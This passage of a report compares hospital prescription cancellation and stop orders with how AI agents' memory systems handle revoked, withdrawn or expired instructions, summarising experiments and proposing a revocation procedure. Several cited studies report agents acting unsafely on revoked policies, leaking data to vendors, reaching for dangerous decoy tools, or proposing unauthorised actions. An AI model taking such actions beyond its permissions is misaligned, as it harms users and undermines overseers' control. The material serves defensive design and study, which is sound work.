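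Some conflicts can't be resolved when they are first found. In an experiment in *MoM* (2026), two reports put the same object in different places, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable. A store that kept only the last report could be right only by luck. The paper's system recorded both reports, flagged the conflict when asked, and waited for a later check to settle it. After the check, it answered 97.9% of 140 questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept all the raw text and had the model work out the answer from it each time. Doctors do the same when they mark a drug as unconfirmed until the family brings in the bottles.

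These rules work only if the software detects that two entries conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) includes a simple detector that looks for opposing words in an agent's memories. It identified only 18% of the memory collections that contained a conflict. Such a detector would miss the conflict between the release freeze and a note that version 3 has shipped, because the two contain no opposing words.

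### Keep, patch or discard

People also change their minds while an agent is working. By then the agent may have a dozen intermediate results, and it has to decide which it can still use. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares ways of choosing whether to keep each result, patch it with little work or discard it.

In the paper's example, an agent looking for a hotel has run a search, filtered the results by location, and then filtered them by rating. If the user adds, "also check the reviews", all of this work remains valid. If the user says, "never mind the fancy options", the agent drops the rating filter and adjusts the ranking it was about to do. But if the user would rather be near the airport, both filters are out of date, because the rating filter was applied to hotels in the wrong part of town.

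A model that looks only at the rating filter will probably miss this, because the user said nothing about ratings. Chowdhury proves that the problem doesn't depend on how capable the model is. Two plans can contain the same step, with its own condition unchanged, while the step before it is still valid in only one of them. Any model that sees only the step itself has the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which will be wrong for one of the plans.

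Chowdhury then tested three models on 188 artificial plans. A score of 0 meant no saving over starting again, and 1 meant the largest possible saving. The item-by-item method asked the model about each result separately. A second method also told the model whether the steps feeding into that result were still valid. In the third, the model answered one question about what the user had changed, and ordinary code traced the consequences through the plan.

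| Model | Item by item | With the status of earlier steps | One question, then code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

GPT-4o also reused 30 outdated results when it judged item by item, while no model reused any with one question and code. On a set of travel-planning tasks, GPT-4o scored 0.44 item by item and 0.90 with the single question, even though Chowdhury had reworded the user's changes less directly for that test.

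Item-by-item judgement worked well on another set of tasks, where GPT-4o scored 0.985 and reused one outdated result in 150 cases, perhaps because the goals depended less on one another. The three models are also old, and newer ones may reason better about each item, though the proof implies that they would still need access to the earlier steps. The bigger limitation is that the code had a complete record of which results depended on which others. An ordinary memory store has no such record, and PACMI faces the same obstacle.

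A smaller experiment used GPT-5 with real tools. When the agent kept its work and the whole conversation after a change of plan, it completed 11% of tasks, no better than starting again. When it kept the work but replaced the conversation with a short summary of what was done and what remained, it completed 52%. Removing the old discussion evidently helped, but it could easily remove an instruction like "ask before deleting" too, unless the summary included standing instructions as well as tasks.

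The judge that failed was given only one item, whereas a doctor who reviews a drug knows the patient has just left intensive care. These results therefore need not contradict the hospital practice of deciding on each drug. An agent can work in the same order as the doctor, who first establishes what has changed, then uses the recorded reason for each item to find those affected, and finally makes an explicit decision on every item, affected or not.

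For the invented patient, leaving intensive care would trigger a review of the acid suppressant, and the end of the procedure would trigger a review of the blood thinner. A doctor would still have to decide on both, because they can tell little about the patient's risk of bleeding from the date of the procedure. The release freeze is simpler because, if its entry names the release as the reason, code could end it when the release goes out, without asking anyone. A message that appears to withdraw "ask before deleting" should go to the developer who gave the instruction, since the team could permanently lose files if the agent guesses wrong.

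## Cancelling an instruction everywhere it is held

For years, most American clinics sent new prescriptions to pharmacies electronically but cancelled them by phone or fax, so pharmacies kept supplying drugs that doctors had stopped. Electronic cancellation messages have since fixed much of this problem in the health systems that have measured it. AI agents have a similar problem, because some memory systems keep an instruction after someone withdraws it and later return it to the agent as if it still applied.

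### Why pharmacies kept supplying stopped drugs

*CancelRx*, by Chui, Brown and colleagues, describes how UW Health, a Wisconsin health system, cancelled prescriptions before October 2017. When a doctor stopped a drug, the clinic's software created a task for the medical assistants to phone or fax the pharmacy. The task went to the assistants' shared folder, so it was often unclear who was responsible for it. Some assistants called about every patient, others called only about drugs they thought risky, and some didn't know the folder existed. The assistants had received almost no training in the task.

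Doctors had little reason to suspect a problem. In ACP Internist's *'Discontinued' medications a problem when using EHRs*, the physician Adrienne Allen explains that most record systems prompt doctors for a reason when they stop a drug, which "gives the impression that the information's going somewhere". Allen had assumed it was, until a patient came back still taking a drug that Allen had stopped. *Automatic Errors* (Lourenco, Bursua and Groo, 2016) describes five more patients whose pharmacies dispensed drugs that a doctor had already stopped electronically.

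Some prescribers typed the cancellation into a free-text field of a new prescription. In *Analysis of medication therapy discontinuation orders in new electronic prescriptions*, Yang, Ward-Charlerie and colleagues (2018) call this an inappropriate use of the new-prescription message. Someone at the pharmacy then had to notice the text and cancel the old prescription by hand.

*Pharmacy dispensing of electronically discontinued medications* (Allen and Sequist, 2012) followed 83,902 drugs that doctors at a Massachusetts group practice had stopped. All were long-term drugs, such as statins, blood thinners and drugs for diabetes or high blood pressure. Over the next 12 months, the group's own pharmacies dispensed 1,218 of them (1.5%) at least once. The clinics and pharmacies belonged to the same organisation but used separate computer systems, according to MDedge.

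Allen estimated from a review of selected charts that about 12% of the wrongly dispensed drugs were associated with harm, most often reactions such as low blood pressure, a slow heart rate or a cough. The study didn't cover outside pharmacies, which filled about half of the group's prescriptions. Allen expected the error rate at those pharmacies to be the same or higher.

*Evaluation of the frequency of dispensing electronically discontinued medications and associated outcomes* (Copi, Kelley and Fisher, 2018) reports a rate of about 5% in another academic health system. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, Copi and colleagues started with more than 10,000 prescriptions that patients had picked up at three Michigan Medicine pharmacies, and checked how many a doctor had already stopped. Allen and Sequist instead measured the share of stopped drugs that a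 pharmacy went on to dispense. The 5% is about three times their figure, but the two percentages are not estimates of the same rate.

### How CancelRx works

CancelRx is a standard electronic message that cancels a prescription at the pharmacy. At UW Health it works like this:

1. A doctor stops a drug in the clinic's record. The software sends a CancelRx message unless the doctor opts out, according to *Impact of CancelRx on discontinuation of controlled substance prescriptions*.
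2. The message travels through Surescripts, the network that carried the original prescription.
3. The pharmacy's software looks for the original prescription's order number. If it finds a match, it cancels the prescription and locks it so that staff can't sell the drug.
4. If the software finds no match, a pharmacist can look through the patient's record and match the message by hand.
5. If the pharmacist can't find the prescription either, or another pharmacy now has it, the clinic receives a "denied" response and its software creates a task for staff to follow up.

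The order number lets the software find the right prescription without comparing drug names and doses. The denied response is also useful because the clinic learns that the cancellation failed. Under the old system, the doctor couldn't tell whether a cancellation fax had worked or had never been sent.

Chui and colleagues counted a cancellation as successful if the pharmacy's software showed it within 72 hours. In the year before UW Health switched on CancelRx, about 34% of cancellations succeeded. The rate jumped to about 93% at the switch and stayed there for the following year. The average delay fell from about half a day to less than the pharmacy data could measure, because the data recorded only dates.

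Before CancelRx, staff cancelled drugs more reliably for patients with several serious illnesses, presumably because they took more care with those patients. Afterwards, the rate was higher for healthier patients. Patient Safety Solutions gives earlier success rates of about 26% for primary care clinics and 44% for specialist clinics, and this difference disappeared once the message was automatic.

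The 34% may be slightly too low, because the older records often lacked an order number, so the researchers could have missed some matches. All 15 pharmacies belonged to UW Health, so the study doesn't show how well CancelRx works between separate organisations. The prescriber and the pharmacy both have to switch CancelRx on. Surescripts dates the message to 2010 but notes that it was optional for both, which helps explain why so many pharmacies couldn't receive it.

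Cancelling a prescription record is useful only if it keeps the drug from the patient, so Pitts, Olson and colleagues (2023) counted sales in *Pharmacy e-Prescription Dispensing Before and After CancelRx Implementation*. They studied 53,298 prescriptions that doctors in another health system had stopped. Before CancelRx, the system's pharmacies sold 8.0% of these drugs within six months of the stop, and afterwards they sold 1.4%. CancelRx is the most likely cause because the drop was immediate and lasting, although the study had no comparison group.

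The 8.0% is much higher than Allen and Sequist's 1.5%, perhaps partly because Pitts and colleagues counted any sale made at least one minute after the prescription was stopped, which would include drugs already waiting at the counter. About 14% of the stopped prescriptions produced no CancelRx message.

### What automatic cancellation got wrong

*The impact of electronic communication of medication discontinuation (CancelRx) on medication safety* (Pitts, Yang and Woodroof, 2022) reports that, in an earlier pilot, CancelRx eliminated sales of stopped drugs but also unintentionally cancelled some prescriptions. Pharmacists at UW Health had the same problem, often after a hospital discharge. A patient might have one prescription at the hospital's outpatient pharmacy for immediate use and another at their usual pharmacy for the long term, and staff would send a cancellation too early or by accident.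 Because the pharmacy couldn't reverse the cancellation, the lock that prevents a commission error turned some of these mistakes into omission errors.

The number of cancellations UW Health pharmacists received also rose, from about three to five a week to 20 to 50. Many concerned finished antibiotics or prescriptions with no refills left, and the complaints were so strong that managers considered switching CancelRx off. Pharmacists also wanted the messages to include the reason for the stop. At first most of them investigated each message, but by nine months many just clicked to dismiss it. This did little harm, because the software had already cancelled the prescription and the click only confirmed that someone had seen the message.

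CancelRx probably wouldn't have helped Mrs Midson, because it cancels prescriptions that the same record system sent, and her dalteparin prescription came from her family doctor's practice. The hospital would still have had to tell the practice. Agents have this problem whenever the person who withdraws an instruction doesn't control every place that holds it.

### Memory systems that return withdrawn instructions

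When a new fact contradicts an old one, many agent memory systems mark the old one as invalid but keep it, so people can check later what the agent had been told. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses five memory systems (Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee) to test whether this mark stops an agent from acting on the old fact.

Each of their nine scenarios paired a revoked text that allowed or ordered something harmful with a current policy that prohibited it. In one, the revoked policy let staff send people's personal data to outside vendors. The agent queried the memory system with an ordinary question, read the returned records, and chose between a safe and an unsafe action. It received only the text of each record, without its date or status, which Shen and colleagues say is usual. They ran every scenario ten times on each of nine models from six companies,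 including GPT-5.5, Grok-4 and Kimi K2.6.

The researchers first entered the revocation in each system's own format, except in Zep, which doesn't allow this. Langmem and cognee deleted the old policy, and mem0 hid it by default. Graphiti returned it, and so did mem0 when the researchers turned off its filter. In these two configurations, the revoked policy ranked above the current one in every scenario. The researchers then compared several defences across 1,620 trials:

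| Defence | Trials with an unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| A prompt telling the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the chosen action, using the revoked text | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The prompt helped little because nothing in the context showed which policy had been superseded. The filter did not rely on the model's judgement. With the same stored data, agents took 341 unsafe actions with mem0's filter off and none in 810 trials with it on.

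A stronger model didn't reliably help. Grok-4-Fast chose the unsafe action least often (15.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often (60.0%), while GPT-5.5 did so in 33.3% of trials. The rate was 12.9% in scenarios where the system prompt also prohibited the action, compared with 81.0% where it didn't. But the two rates come from different scenarios, and models tend to refuse some of the prohibited actions, such as deleting audit logs, even without a prohibition.

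The 43.1% is probably a poor estimate of how often this happens in practice. Shen and colleagues wrote the policies themselves and note that the revoked ones tended to have more absolute wording, which may explain their rank and influence. The agents also had only two choices, so they couldn't ask which policy applied. The filter's result is more reliable, since a policy that never reaches the agent can't mislead it.

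But a filter works only if the old instruction has been marked as revoked, and a change stated in ordinary language often leaves it unmarked. When the researchers entered the change as plain text, mem0, langmem and cognee marked the old policy as revoked in none of the nine scenarios. Graphiti did so in four and Zep in six, but Zep doesn't show the mark to the application. A developer who tells an agent in passing that a rule no longer applies, much like a doctor who types a cancellation into a new prescription, depends on someone or something reading the sentence and cancelling the original.

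Shen and colleagues built a guard for cases without a mark. It compares the returned records and withholds the older of two that conflict. In one memory system, an early version had no dates, so it inferred each record's age from its place in the search results. It withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both records and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

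Even so, the guard is less reliable than a mark. When the policies came from plain text, it reduced unsafe actions on Zep only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials, and it did slightly worse than no defence on Graphiti and cognee. Across all the systems in these tests, it also wrongly withheld 22 of 132 current records.

### When the agent has already written down a decision

Filtering out the revoked instruction doesn't remove what the agent has already concluded from it. Suppose an agent follows a revoked policy, approves a release, and records the approval in its memory. The approval is a new entry that isn't marked as revoked, so the filter lets it through.

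Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by storing the unsafe decisions as ordinary records in 356 runs. New agents then worked on related tasks with the filter on. They acted unsafely in 72% of runs on the first task and 83% on the third, although the revoked policy never reached them. When Graphiti processed the decisions in its normal way, it discarded most of them, and the unsafe rate with the filter on was 7% to 13%. An application that logs every decision would have an unsafe rate closer to the higher figures.

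Adding a second agent as a reviewer didn't provide much protection either. With no filter, a reviewer that searched the same memory store made the unsafe choice in 96% of the runs where the first agent had done so. The reviewer used its own query and wasn't shown the first agent's proposal, but its search still returned the revoked policy. Neither agent acted unsafely when the filter was applied to every agent's reads.

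In another test, the researchers gave agents decoy tools. Agents tried to use a dangerous one in 17.2% of runs without a defence and 2.2% with the filter. A guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands left the rate at 17.2%, because the revoked policies mostly led agents to do things the guardrail didn't classify as dangerous. A tool check that looked up whether the permission was still valid might have done better, but the researchers didn't test one.

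### Stopping work already under way

An agent may already be carrying out an instruction when someone withdraws it. Pressing "stop" then sends a cancellation request, and the response may confirm only that the request arrived. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, part of an agent platform's documentation, explains that a "canceled" status does not prove an active worker has stopped. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that a server stop processing a cancelled request and send no response to it, but requires neither. The program that cancelled the request may therefore get no confirmation that the work stopped.

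In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six software frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, by cancelling runs while a tool was working. In every framework, at least one set-up let the tool's action take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Some frameworks had the same fault with time limits. OpenAI's SDK avoided it in one case by not allowing a time limit on a tool that it couldn't interrupt. Khan used no language model in these tests, so a better model wouldn't fix the problem. The damage is usually limited to the one action in progress, but that action could be a payment.

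Subagents add places where an old instruction can remain. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) describes a manager agent that keeps a map of its subagents' tasks and how they depend on each other. The manager can cancel a running task and rewrite or remove tasks that haven't started. *Agentao* (2026) describes software that passes a cancellation on to background subagents and to any tools that support it, and records how each one ended. These designs make it possible to find the running copies of an instruction, but neither source measures how often a cancellation reaches all of them.

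Stopping the agent that issued an instruction isn't enough once other agents have read it. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a smart home where a planning agent wrote a faulty device schedule and an assistant read it and controlled a lamp. When the researchers blocked the planner's output 15 seconds after the assistant started work, the assistant still sent 13 faulty lamp commands per run. Shutting off every device stopped the commands, but it also stopped an unrelated agent that was working properly.

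Zhan and colleagues' system records what each agent has read, so it could block the faulty commands without stopping the unrelated agent. The schedule was wrong from the start rather than withdrawn, but a withdrawn instruction would spread the same way. When the alarm went off, almost none of the commands that could still be prevented had been issued, so clearing the queue of waiting actions would have missed nearly all of them.

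Text that a model has already produced can also reach a program after the request is cancelled. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, aborted requests to a model server 18 times and found that users' programs still received 170 tokens from the abandoned work, because the text was already in a queue. Their system, RETIRE, gives each plan a version number and checks it again at delivery.

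When a user changes the plan, RETIRE first withdraws the old plan's permission to deliver anything. It then stops the remaining work, keeps any completed work the new plan can reuse, starts the new plan, and clears away what is left of the old one. Withdrawing permission first means the old plan loses its effect at once, even if its computation takes a while to stop.

The researchers replayed the busiest two minutes from a month of recorded interruptions to coding agents. An ordinary server delivered 40,499 tokens from abandoned plans, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output. With RETIRE, the server delivered none, and all nine final plans made progress. But RETIRE controls only what the model server delivers, so it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

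Trying to undo an action can make things worse when nobody knows whether the action happened. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) warns against attempting a remedy in that case. For instance, an agent that refunds a payment that never went through gives money away. The refund tool should first check whether the payment went through.

### A procedure for cancelling an instruction

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to establish that a withdrawn permission can no longer cause new actions. It first stops anyone from issuing new work under the permission. Each service that could act on the permission then puts up a fence, a block at the point where the action would take effect, and reports what it had accepted before the fence went up. The services also have to account for messages in transit, because two services can both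 report empty queues while a message is travelling between them.

The result is "quiescent" if every service has given enough evidence, "not quiescent" if some work is still running, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A service that doesn't reply before a deadline counts as indeterminate, never as stopped. The procedure lets work continue if it has a separate, valid permission, so a subagent shared by two teams can keep working for one when the other withdraws its request.

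Zhu and Wang prove that the method is sound if its assumptions hold, chiefly that it covers every route by which the permission could have an effect. They also ran a small set of scripted tests without real outside services. An action scheduled earlier still went through in the three runs where they only sent a cancellation or only withdrew the permission, but it failed in the four runs where they also used a fence.

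Combined with the experience of CancelRx, this suggests the following procedure for agents:

1. Record who is withdrawing the instruction, when and why, and what replaces it, if anything. Give the instruction an identifier if it doesn't have one.
2. Stop the agent from passing the instruction to new subagents or writing it into new notes.
3. Block the actions it allowed, at the tools that perform them.
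4. Use the instruction inventory to find every holder, including running subagents, scheduled jobs, and notes or decisions based on the instruction.
5. Send each holder the identifier and the reason, and require a reply: cancelled, not found, already carried out, or unable to cancel.
6. Find out which actions took effect before the block, and only then decide what to undo.
7. Keep the case open until every holder has replied, and give a named person the job of chasing the rest.

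Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on agents. Keeping an identifier on every copy of an instruction is likely to be the hardest part. Pharmacy software can match an order number, but an agent usually rewrites instructions in its own words when it makes notes or briefs a subagent, and the number will be lost unless the software attaches it to each copy. Without an identifier, someone has to search for copies by meaning, with the same risk of wrong matches as Shen and colleagues' guard.

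In the previous section's invented example, a developer told a coding agent to delete old test data without asking. A colleague now says the data are still needed, so the developer withdraws the permission. By then the agent has saved the permission in a note, started a subagent to do the deleting, and scheduled another clean-up for tonight.

| Where the permission is | What to do | What counts as an acknowledgement |
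|---|---|---|
| Deletion tool | Require approval for every deletion again | A test deletion waits for approval |
| Memory store | Mark the note as withdrawn and filter it from every read | A new search no longer returns it |
| Current conversation | State the withdrawal, then continue in a new session without the old permission | The new session's context doesn't contain it |
| Running subagent | Stop it | Its process has ended and the tool shows no deletion in progress |
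| Tonight's clean-up | Remove it from the schedule | The scheduler no longer lists it |
| Files already deleted | Check the tool's log, then restore them from a backup if there is one | The colleague confirms that the data are back |

The block on the tool comes first because it protects the remaining files during the other steps and covers any copy of the permission that the developer has forgotten. The block should be easy to lift. If the developer has withdrawn the wrong permission, the agent needs a way to get it back, which UW Health's pharmacists didn't have.

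## Giving instructions an end date

An instruction with an end date stops unless someone renews it, so nobody has to remember to cancel it. Hospitals have used automatic stop orders this way since at least the early 1990s, mainly for antibiotics. These orders reduce unnecessary treatment, but they sometimes end treatment that a patient still needs. Similarly, an end date can stop an instruction that an agent should still follow, and this risk is much greater for some instructions than for others.

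### How automatic stop orders work

An automatic stop order is a hospital rule that ends every order of a certain type after a fixed time. Doctors often start antibiotics before they have test results, and the rule makes them reconsider once the results arrive. *Impact of Four-Day Automatic-Stop Orders on the Duration of Antibiotic Treatment* (Oliver, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-day limit at a community hospital in Illinois. When the four days are up, the doctor may stop the drug, change to a narrower or broader one, or switch the patient to tablets.

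Limits vary with the drug and the patient. *Implementation of an Automatic 36-hour Stop Order on Empiric Meropenem Usage* (Parker, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes a 36-hour option for children with sepsis. *Assessing an intervention to improve the safety of automatic stop orders* (Dutcher, Yeager and colleagues, 2020) reports on three Pennsylvania hospitals with a seven-day limit on antimicrobials (drugs against bacteria, viruses and fungi). Doctors there could choose a 90-day limit for some drugs used to prevent infection, but rarely did.

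Hospitals also differ in whom they warn. In the hospital Koppel and colleagues studied, the only reminder was on a paper chart that doctors had largely stopped using. *Stop in Time*, a review of antibiotic use in newborns, describes a stop order that gave no warning. The drug ended after the last planned dose unless a clinician wrote a new order.

### Benefits and harms for antibiotics

Tolia and colleagues found that newborns received less antibiotic treatment under the stop order without a warning, with no increase in adverse events. But infection in the first days of life is uncommon, so most of these babies probably didn't need more treatment. The result may not hold for patients who are more likely to have an infection. Hospitals can also watch for harm from stopping too early. The neonatal unit in *Successful establishment and five-year sustainability of a neonatal-specific antimicrobial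 stewardship program* tracked deaths and positive blood cultures alongside its 48-hour stop order.

Other hospitals have reported harm. Dutcher and colleagues cite a 1991 report by Cleary and colleagues in which a stop order mistakenly ended six antibiotic courses within one year. Four of the patients stayed in hospital longer, and the lapse may have contributed to one death.

In November 2015, the three Pennsylvania hospitals began checking for such mistakes. Pharmacists used a dashboard that listed each antimicrobial order as soon as it expired, and contacted the doctor if the notes suggested that the patient still needed the drug. They contacted doctors about 401 orders in 13 months, and doctors reordered the drug in 295 cases. Of the 401 orders, 59 were for high-risk infections such as sepsis, and doctors reordered 52 of those. Some doctors would have noticed without the call, so the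 figures overstate how many patients would have gone without treatment. Each call took 5 to 10 minutes.

The hospitals also taught doctors to use the 90-day limit. Dutcher and colleagues measured the combined effect by counting missed doses of low-dose co-trimoxazole, a preventive antibiotic that doctors rarely stop on purpose. Missed doses fell from 8.4% to 6.2%. The study had no comparison group and can't separate the effect of the calls from that of the 90-day limit. Many doses were still missed afterwards, perhaps partly because pharmacists saw an order only after it had expired.

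### Hard stops, prompts and planned durations

An end date can work in three ways:

- **Hard stop:** the order ends at a standard time unless someone renews it.
- **Prompt to review:** someone receives a reminder to decide, but the order continues if they don't.
- **Planned duration:** the prescriber chooses an end date for this patient, such as a seven-day course.

A scheduled antibiotic review, sometimes called a time-out, prompts the doctor to reconsider the treatment. The prompt can't end a needed treatment by itself, but a busy doctor can ignore it.

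Studies of urinary catheters allow a rough comparison of stop orders and reminders. Catheters can cause infections, and doctors forget about them. According to *Written reminders can reduce the length of time patients have urinary catheters*, over a third of attending physicians don't know that their patients have one.

In a randomised trial of 692 patients at three Ontario hospitals, one group had prewritten stop orders to remove a patient's urinary catheter if the patient didn't meet set criteria for keeping it, and the other had usual care. The stop orders reduced catheter use by 1.34 days per patient and inappropriate use by 1.69 days. But urinary infections were about as common with stop orders (19.0% of patients) as without them (20.2%), and the small difference could easily be due to chance. MDedge points out that some urine cultures were missing and that the reduction in catheter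 use may have been too small to affect infections.

Staff had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6% of the stop-order group and 7.0% of the other group. This difference could also be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the risk.

HCPLive's *Reminder systems can reduce catheter associated UTIs* reports a review by Meddings and colleagues of 14 studies. Taken together, stop orders and reminders shortened catheter use by 2.61 days per patient. The reduction was statistically significant in the studies of stop orders but not in those of reminders. This suggests stop orders work better, but it isn't a direct comparison. The written reminder in the AHRQ-funded study did shorten catheter use.

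Stop orders are probably safer for catheters than for antibiotics because staff soon notice when a patient still needs a catheter and can put it back. A patient who misses a preventive antibiotic may feel no different until an infection develops. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory notes that the harm from a missed drug ranges from insignificant to severe, depending on the drug and the patient. A single time limit for all drugs would therefore make little sense.

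There is less evidence on planned durations. *A targeted antimicrobial pharmacy technician ward service improves stewardship and patient-centred care* (Rodger, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) supports recording stop dates in the prescribing system so that patients get the right length of treatment. This is sensible, since the person who chooses the date knows why the patient needs the drug, but the date can still be wrong if the patient recovers slowly.

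### Which of an agent's instructions can lapse safely

If an agent's temporary permission lapses too early, the agent has to ask again, so the user notices at once and can renew it. But when a prohibition lapses too early, the agent goes ahead without asking, and the user may notice only after the harm is done.

Let *p* be the chance that an instruction is out of date when its end date arrives, *K* the harm from keeping an outdated instruction, and *L* the harm from losing one that people still need. Letting the instruction lapse is the better default if *pK* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently if *p* > *L*/(*K* + *L*).

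If losing files is 99 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the rule "ask before deleting" should lapse only when the chance that it is out of date is above 99%. A permission to delete files without asking should lapse when that chance is above 1%, because keeping an outdated permission could lose files, while dropping a valid one would only lead to an unnecessary question. Nobody will know the exact ratio, but the two thresholds are so far apart that rough estimates are enough.

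The release freeze is a harder case. Suppose the agent's note says that the freeze lasts until Friday, but the team postpones the release to Monday. If the freeze ended automatically on Friday, new changes could go in just before the release. The freeze should therefore end when the release goes out, as in the earlier inventory. On the planned date, the agent should only check whether the release has happened. If it hasn't, the freeze stays and the agent asks the team for a new date. The Ontario catheter orders also depended on a condition rather than a date.

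The instruction "Ask before deleting" should have no end date. The developer never said whether it covered one task or all of them, so at the start of the next task the agent should ask whether it still applies, and keep following it if nobody answers. An exception to the instruction, such as the one for old test data, should end when the task ends.

Sometimes restarting something automatically and leaving it paused can both cause serious harm. In the apixaban case that HSSIB investigated, restarting the drug automatically could have caused a bleed, while leaving it paused exposed the patient to a stroke. Similarly, if an agent pauses a company's backups while it moves a database, restarting them too early could interfere with the move, and forgetting to restart them could lead to lost data. A person has to decide when to restart, so the prompt to decide needs to go to someone else if the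 first person doesn't respond.

| Type of instruction | Example | Suggested default | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary permission | Delete old test data without asking | Hard stop when the task ends | The agent has to ask again |
| Temporary restriction | Release freeze | Ends when the release is out, with a prompt on the planned date | The freeze stays |
| Lasting safeguard | Ask before deleting | No end date, with occasional prompts to review | The rule stays |
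| Routine preference | Where to send a report | No end date, with a prompt when the recipients change | The agent keeps using the address |
| Risky pause | No backups during a database move | Prompt on a set date | The prompt goes to a second person |

These defaults are inferred from hospital evidence and the consequences of each mistake. No published study appears to have tested expiry dates on ordinary standing instructions.

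*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. Its 234 scenarios include temporary exceptions that lapse, mixed with other kinds of change. Some also check whether the agent wrongly drops a decision that still stands. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current answer 20.5% of the time, and Fan and colleagues' own system did so 36.3% of the time. STALE doesn't test expiry, because Chao and colleagues asked its questions while the newer information still applied.

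### Why software should compare the dates

Writing an end date into a note may not be enough, because a model can correctly identify a date as past and still act as if it weren't. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, using conversations about appointments. In one, a user booked a medical check-up for 6 May and returned on 5 June to ask how to plan the evening. Some agents told the user to prepare for the check-up, even though its date had passed.

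Su and colleagues examined 346 answers that four models gave after the appointment date. In 342 of them, the model's reasoning noted that the date had passed, but 120 answers still treated the appointment as upcoming. Nearly all of these 120 came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never made this mistake, so such mistakes may become rarer as models improve.

Adding today's date to the request reduced such answers from 71 to 28 in 118 matched pairs. When the software also compared the dates and told the model whether the appointment had passed, such answers fell from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The comparison takes one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it to the model.

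Even then, about half of the answers contained wording associated with a completed appointment, though some of it was hedged. The user might have missed or moved the check-up. An agent could make the same mistake with the freeze by assuming the release went out on schedule, so the software should report whether the release has happened as well as whether the date has passed.

Expired instructions, like superseded ones, should stay on record as history. *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, gives the example of an expired insurance policy that still covers an accident that happened while it was in force. Similarly, an agent reviewing last month's changes needs to know that a freeze applied then.

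Some memory systems let old notes fade instead of giving them an end date. In *Caching for the Future*, Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026) multiply a memory's initial value by *e*^(−*πt*/*τ*), where *t* is the memory's age, *τ* is its expected useful life and *π* is a rating of how quickly that type of memory goes out of date. At the end of its expected useful life, a short-lived memory rated 0.9 keeps 41% of its initial value, and a stable fact rated 0.05 keeps 95%. The system normally deletes a memory once its value falls below a threshold.

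Setting the rate of fading by type is better than using one rate for everything, but fading suits facts better than commands. A command such as "Ask before deleting" doesn't gradually become less binding. If the system labelled it as part of a single task, the rule could disappear without anyone deciding to end it. Bhandari and colleagues tested their system on facts and events, and report that its advantage shrank with stronger models.

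### Tracking permissions that expire or end early

Permissions are harder to track when agents can pass them on. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has scheduled a data export. The organisation then withdraws the permission of the manager who authorised it. The export must stop if the agent's permission came only from the manager, but can go ahead if the organisation also gave the agent permission directly. Before the withdrawal, a list of who may do what looks the same in both cases.

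A system therefore has to remember where each permission came from. If *N* people and agents can hold a permission that nobody can withdraw, the system needs *N* bits of memory, one to record whether each of them holds it. Choi and colleagues prove that the system may need *N*² bits if any of them can pass the permission on and withdraw it. For ten people and agents, that is 100 bits instead of 10, which is still very little memory for a computer.

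Models nevertheless had trouble keeping this record. Choi and colleagues gave Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 a series of permission changes in eight batches. After each batch, the model rewrote its notes, with a limit of 1,024 tokens. It then received notice of one more withdrawal and had to allow or deny a request. The cases came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and a pair counted only if the model got both right, so a model that always refused would score zero. In a third of the 96 pairs, the earlier changes included a permission that expired. The others involved direct withdrawals or permissions that ended because someone else had lost theirs.

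| What the model answered from | Qwen3.6, correct pairs out of 96 | Gemma 4, correct pairs out of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 | 61 |
| The full history | 90 | 86 |
| An exact ledger of current permissions and their sources | 94 | 88 |

The exact ledger always fit within the 1,024-token limit, so lack of space can't explain the gap. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, which described the ledger as complete and the notes as possibly incomplete.

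The two models failed differently on permissions that expired. In 19 of the 32 expiry pairs, Qwen3.6 wrote notes in a valid format that led to wrong decisions when a program applied them. Gemma 4's notes led to correct decisions by the program in 30 pairs, but the model itself answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. Better notes would help Qwen3.6 more than Gemma 4.

A short summary can also remove the information needed for the decision. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history. It got none right from a summary of at most 256 tokens, because both cases in each pair had identical summaries. The order of events matters too, since a permission that someone grants and then withdraws differs from one they withdraw and then grant again. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) proves that a memory that ignores order when selecting log entries must fail on some such histories.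 Keeping the last valid change to each item avoids the problem.

In a separate test, Choi and colleagues compared a system that executed whatever Qwen proposed with one that first checked a trusted ledger. Qwen proposed eight unauthorised actions in each set of 128 runs. The system without the check carried out all eight, while the ledger check blocked all eight even though Qwen's own decisions were no better. The tool that performs the action should therefore enforce a permission's end date, just as it blocks actions whose permission has been withdrawn.

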